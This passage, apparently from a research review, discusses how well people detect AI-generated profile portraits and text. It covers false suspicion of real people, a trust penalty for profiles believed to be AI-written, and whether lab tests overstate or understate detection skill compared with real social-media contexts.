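If 1% of portraits were generated, Kim and Kim's participants would wrongly suspect about 17 real people for every generated portrait they caught. The harm is small if the only consequence is an ignored request, but much greater if an employer rejects an applicant or a client drops a freelancer. Mink and colleagues also found that suspicion depended partly on the race and gender of the person in the picture.

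In 2019, Jakesch and colleagues published three experiments in which people judged the trustworthiness of Airbnb hosts from their profiles. When participants believed that some profiles were written by humans and others by AI, they trusted hosts less if the profile was labelled as AI-written, or if they merely suspected it was. This did not happen when they believed that all the profiles had the same kind of author.

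Platforms now have the same mix of human-written and generated profiles. A host can lose bookings because the text sounds machine-written, even if the host wrote every word or only asked an assistant to correct the grammar. The experiments are from 2019, when AI writing was a novelty, and the penalty may have shrunk as such writing became common. A warning that some profiles are generated could still cause this penalty, because it tells readers that the set is mixed.

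Public doubt has another cost. Elmas warns that people could use the forum's record of false accusations to cast doubt on authentic pictures.

### Do tests overstate or understate people's skill?

Josephs and colleagues argue that laboratory studies overestimate how well people detect fakes. Raters in these studies expect fakes, see many of them and give the task their full attention, and detection fell whenever the researchers removed one of these conditions. If these effects add up, a person who catches 85% of generated portraits in a test might catch far fewer while scrolling. Nobody has tested all three conditions together on profiles.

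Tests may also understate people's skill because they remove the context. Yang and colleagues studied 1,420 Twitter accounts with generated faces, and many looked suspicious for reasons unrelated to the portrait. Accounts in the largest group averaged about 10 followers and 15 posts and kept reposting the same few sources. Others repeated scams, had names that didn't fit the face, or posted the phrase "as an AI language model". Ricker and colleagues found that accounts with generated portraits were often newer and had fewer followers, and that many had been created in bulk. A visitor who read the page could often have dismissed such an account without judging the face.

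But researchers found many of these accounts because they behaved suspiciously, so they are unlikely to include a fraudster who patiently maintains one profile. By December 2023, Twitter had suspended only 14.9% of the accounts outside the largest group. Context also did little to help La Gatta and colleagues' participants on their mock social network.

The two views mostly concern different people. Someone accepting connection requests on a phone has little reason to suspect a fake, so tests probably overstate how many fakes that person will notice. A recruiter who already doubts an applicant can call a former employer or ask for a video interview, so a test with a single portrait is little help in predicting whether the recruiter will judge the applicant correctly.
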